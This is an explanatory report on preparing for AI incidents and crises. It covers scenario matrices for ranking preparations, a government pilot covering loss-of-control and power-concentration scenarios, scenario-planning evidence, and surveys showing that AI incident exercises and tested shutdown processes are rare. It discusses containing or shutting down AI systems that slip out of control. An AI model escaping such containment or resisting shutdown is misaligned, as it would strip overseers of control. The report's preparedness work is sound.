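The invented retailer can apply the same rules to four preparations and five scenarios, with ratings that are also invented. Effectiveness is 3 if the preparation would keep the retailer within both of its limits (at most 10,000 wrong approvals from one failure and a wait of at most seven days), 2 if it would help but a limit would still be broken, and 1 if it would make little difference. Externalities are 1 if only the retailer bears the burden and 2 if honest customers have to wait. Each cell lists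 effectiveness, then externalities. N marks a necessary preparation, and a dash marks one that doesn't apply.

| Preparation | Corrupted feed | Corrupted feed, no standby | Customers print labels and keep the goods | Supplier outage hits ten retailers | Payment system stops for over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check against returned goods | 3, 1, N | 2, 1, N | 3, 1, N | – | – |
| Authority to stop the agent at once | 2, 2, N | 2, 2, N | 2, 2 | – | – |
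| Standby with guaranteed capacity | 1, 1 | 2, 1, N | 1, 1 | 3, 2, N | – |
| 48-hour hold on payments | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | – | – |

The guaranteed standby scores 2 for externalities in the supplier outage because it reserves capacity that the other nine retailers could otherwise use, so their customers would wait longer.

Under the no-regret rule, the daily check counts in three of the five scenarios, since each of its first three cells has an effectiveness of at least 2 and externalities of at most 2. If only the second scenario has the highest severity, the counts are:

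| Rule | Daily check | Authority to stop | Guaranteed standby | 48-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Decisive-only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do-no-harm | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Load-bearing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The daily check ranks first or joint first under every rule, so the managers can start on it without agreeing on their attitude to risk. Which option ranks second depends on the rule. The expected-loss comparison also favoured the check, but it undervalued the standby because its list of events didn't include an outage across ten retailers.

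The last column may be the most useful result. None of the four preparations helps if the payment system stops, so the retailer needs to think of a fifth.

The counts also depend on which scenarios are in the table. If the retailer added two more outages that affected many companies, the guaranteed standby would count in four of the seven scenarios under the no-regret rule and overtake the check, which would count in three, even though the retailer's situation hadn't changed. Refusing to give scenarios weights therefore doesn't remove the weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, because the mix of scenarios in the library still weights the results.

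### What the pilot found

In the pilot, most of the rules also produced nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost all of them. If this held up in a full study, a government could begin preparing before it had settled how likely the crises were or how much risk to accept.

The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%, the highest share for any capability. Mobilising institutions seems to help a little in almost every scenario, whereas containment helps in fewer but can end the crisis.

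The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together at short notice was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could help. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were necessary, so a government that had 11 of them might still fail. Four capabilities, all forms of containment, were needed only in existential scenarios.

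These results rest on limited evidence. The researchers did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They treat the specific ranking as tentative and present the work as a demonstration. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so filling it in with several raters would take thousands of judgements. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say that anyone relying on the models would first have to check them against human experts.

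The agreement between the rules is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rules overlap. Anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm test automatically passes the no-regret test, and the worst-case rule is the load-bearing rule applied to just seven scenarios. The paper also defines worst cases somewhat inconsistently, including global catastrophes in one footnote but only existential ones in another. A better test would include a rule that conflicts with the others, such as maximising benefit per pound spent.

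The ratings may also unfairly favour coordination. "Mobilise institutions" is a much broader description than "contain an AI system in use", and a broad capability will fit more scenarios. The raters also assumed that the capabilities needed later in the response would be in place, but a coordinating body is much less useful if nobody can shut the system down.

Even so, the researchers' practical advice from the pilot takes few resources to follow and is hard to fault. They recommend that governments decide in advance which institution leads in each class of crisis, and check whether they have working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. The exercises in Europe and the United States supported similar conclusions.

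The matrix lists what to have ready but not when to use it. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a registry that would fill part of that gap. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do in each scenario and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in the plans, and update the library after drills and real incidents. Such a registry could have revealed that ten retailers were all relying on one standby agent. Companies have reasons to resist filing plans, which limit their freedom to act and can expose weaknesses. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for example with easier access to public contracts, and requiring a bond that a company would lose if it didn't act as promised.

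### Testing a strategy across several futures

Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, proposes a related method for long-term strategy. The strategist asks whether a policy would work in several different futures, rather than what a government needs in a particular crisis. Both methods are based on the view that nobody can forecast AI reliably. The pilot's scenarios are mostly events with a trigger, while those Convergence Analysis describes are exploratory.

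A scenario analysis can, for example, combine two uncertainties: when artificial general intelligence arrives (in about five years, in about 20, or not in any period that matters for planning) and how hard it is to make safe (easy, moderately hard or extremely hard). This gives nine scenarios, and the strategist asks in each one whether a policy makes catastrophe less likely. Slowing AI development, for instance, might be vital if safety is hard and time is short, but harmful if safety is easy.

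The combinations matter because the best answer to one question can depend on the other. Someone might generally prefer a 20-year wait to a five-year one, but prefer the shorter wait if safety were easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

However, the number of worlds grows very fast as uncertainties are added. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through them by hand at about four to six uncertainties. One study of EU competition law had five variables with 486 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6), so it considered each variable separately and lost most of the interactions. Another study listed 14 uncertainties, which allowed more than 15 million combinations. It reduced these to four by surveying experts and grouping their forecasts, but this made it rely on forecasts again, which scenarios were supposed to avoid.

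The pilot stays manageable by using only three axes in each class. Using all six axes in all four classes would have produced 256 scenarios and 16,640 cells to rate. The drawback is that the scenarios in a class don't differ along the axes left out. For example, the power-concentration scenarios in the library don't vary by whether a capability is concentrated.

The two approaches also differ when no option works in every scenario. Convergence Analysis would ask forecasters which group of scenarios is more likely, so scenarios help to choose the questions worth forecasting. Mengesha and colleagues would count the scenarios in which each option works. Forecasting seems better for a major choice between mutually exclusive options, such as whether to slow AI development. Counting is better suited to choosing among modest preparations, when a government can fund several.

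The methods can also be used to check each other. The researchers compared their library with the UK Government Office for Science's five possible worlds for 2030, and judged that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. The library fitted a world of rapid AI progress much better than one of slow progress, so its priorities may not be robust if progress is slow.

### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

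All of this assumes that working through scenarios leads to better decisions, but there is little direct evidence that it does. A literature search in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them measured confidence and got opposite results. In a field study, companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

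In the third experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied 252 graduate management students. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just used an elaborate method may well feel that they decided better.

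Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for US transport planners who faced real decisions about investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert first said which investments to make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts within each type of organisation to one of three or four scenarios. The experts discussed their scenario in a group, rated the investments for it, and answered the original questions again. They then heard from the other groups and answered once more.

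In the two workshops that measured confidence, the results from before the exercise to after all the scenarios were:

| Workshop | Judgements compared | Changed | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department, 16 investments | 343 | 55% | No significant change |
| Ocean port, 15 investments | 285 | 69% | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

Many individual answers changed, but the experts as a group became neither more nor less confident. After working through a single scenario, experts favoured investments more if they were useful in that scenario and less if they weren't. After seeing several, they preferred more flexible options.

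There was no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. Some people give a different answer whenever they are asked twice, so the scenarios can't be credited with all of the changes. But it is harder to explain in that way why an expert's view of a highway moved towards whichever future the researchers assigned. This pattern is also a warning that an organisation that rehearses only one AI scenario will probably over-prepare for it, much as the UK did with flu.

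These studies concern investment and strategy, not incidents, and none of them checked whether the decisions turned out well. A retail chain or a bank with many similar branches could test incident response more directly. It would choose half of the branches at random, give them an exercise and fix any gaps the exercise revealed. Six months later, it would run the same unannounced drill in every branch and compare how long each took to stop the faulty system. It could also check whether, among the exercised branches, only those that had fixed their gaps did better.

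### How often anyone tests

Most of the evidence on how common AI exercises are comes from surveys by organisations with a commercial interest in the subject. The surveys differ in their respondents and questions, but their results broadly agree that testing is uncommon.

KPMG, which advises banks on risk, surveyed 150 UK banking executives and found that 93% believed they could keep operating through a large AI disruption. Yet 26% had never run a scenario test for the failure of an AI system, and 47% had run only one. At least 19% were therefore confident without having run such a test, even if none of the 7% who lacked confidence had run one either.

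ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals. According to *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026), 64% reported no exercises for AI incidents, 17% included such incidents in wider cyber exercises, and 8% ran AI exercises regularly. Among the 494 European respondents, 71% reported none. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that 3% had mature, formal procedures for AI incidents, a figure that also seems to describe the European group.

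These exercises cover a narrow range of subjects. Hinton lists the common ones as sensitive data leaking through AI systems, AI-assisted fraud and phishing, and misuse by employees. The list doesn't include, for example, a refund agent that approves the wrong claims without anyone noticing. This may be because ISACA asked security staff, and often either another team or nobody is responsible for failures that don't involve an attacker.

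A separate poll, ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), found that 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI systems down and tested it regularly. Some who didn't know the shutdown time may work at organisations that have a plan, since an auditor, for example, may never have needed to ask. But shutdown time is one of the main inputs to any loss estimate, and an organisation could measure it with a single drill. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits if employers find these numbers alarming.

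Less is known about governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Around 40% had fairly stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. A country could score well without having rehearsed anything, because the figures cover arrangements rather than exercises, or badly because it rehearses in secret.

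The UK comes closest to a regular national test. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a red team to challenge the findings. But the national risk register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues also found that no department was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

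Cost is probably not the main obstacle. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident response plans and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important. Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but response plans are among the cheaper measures on the list, and an organisation can write and rehearse a first version with its own staff.
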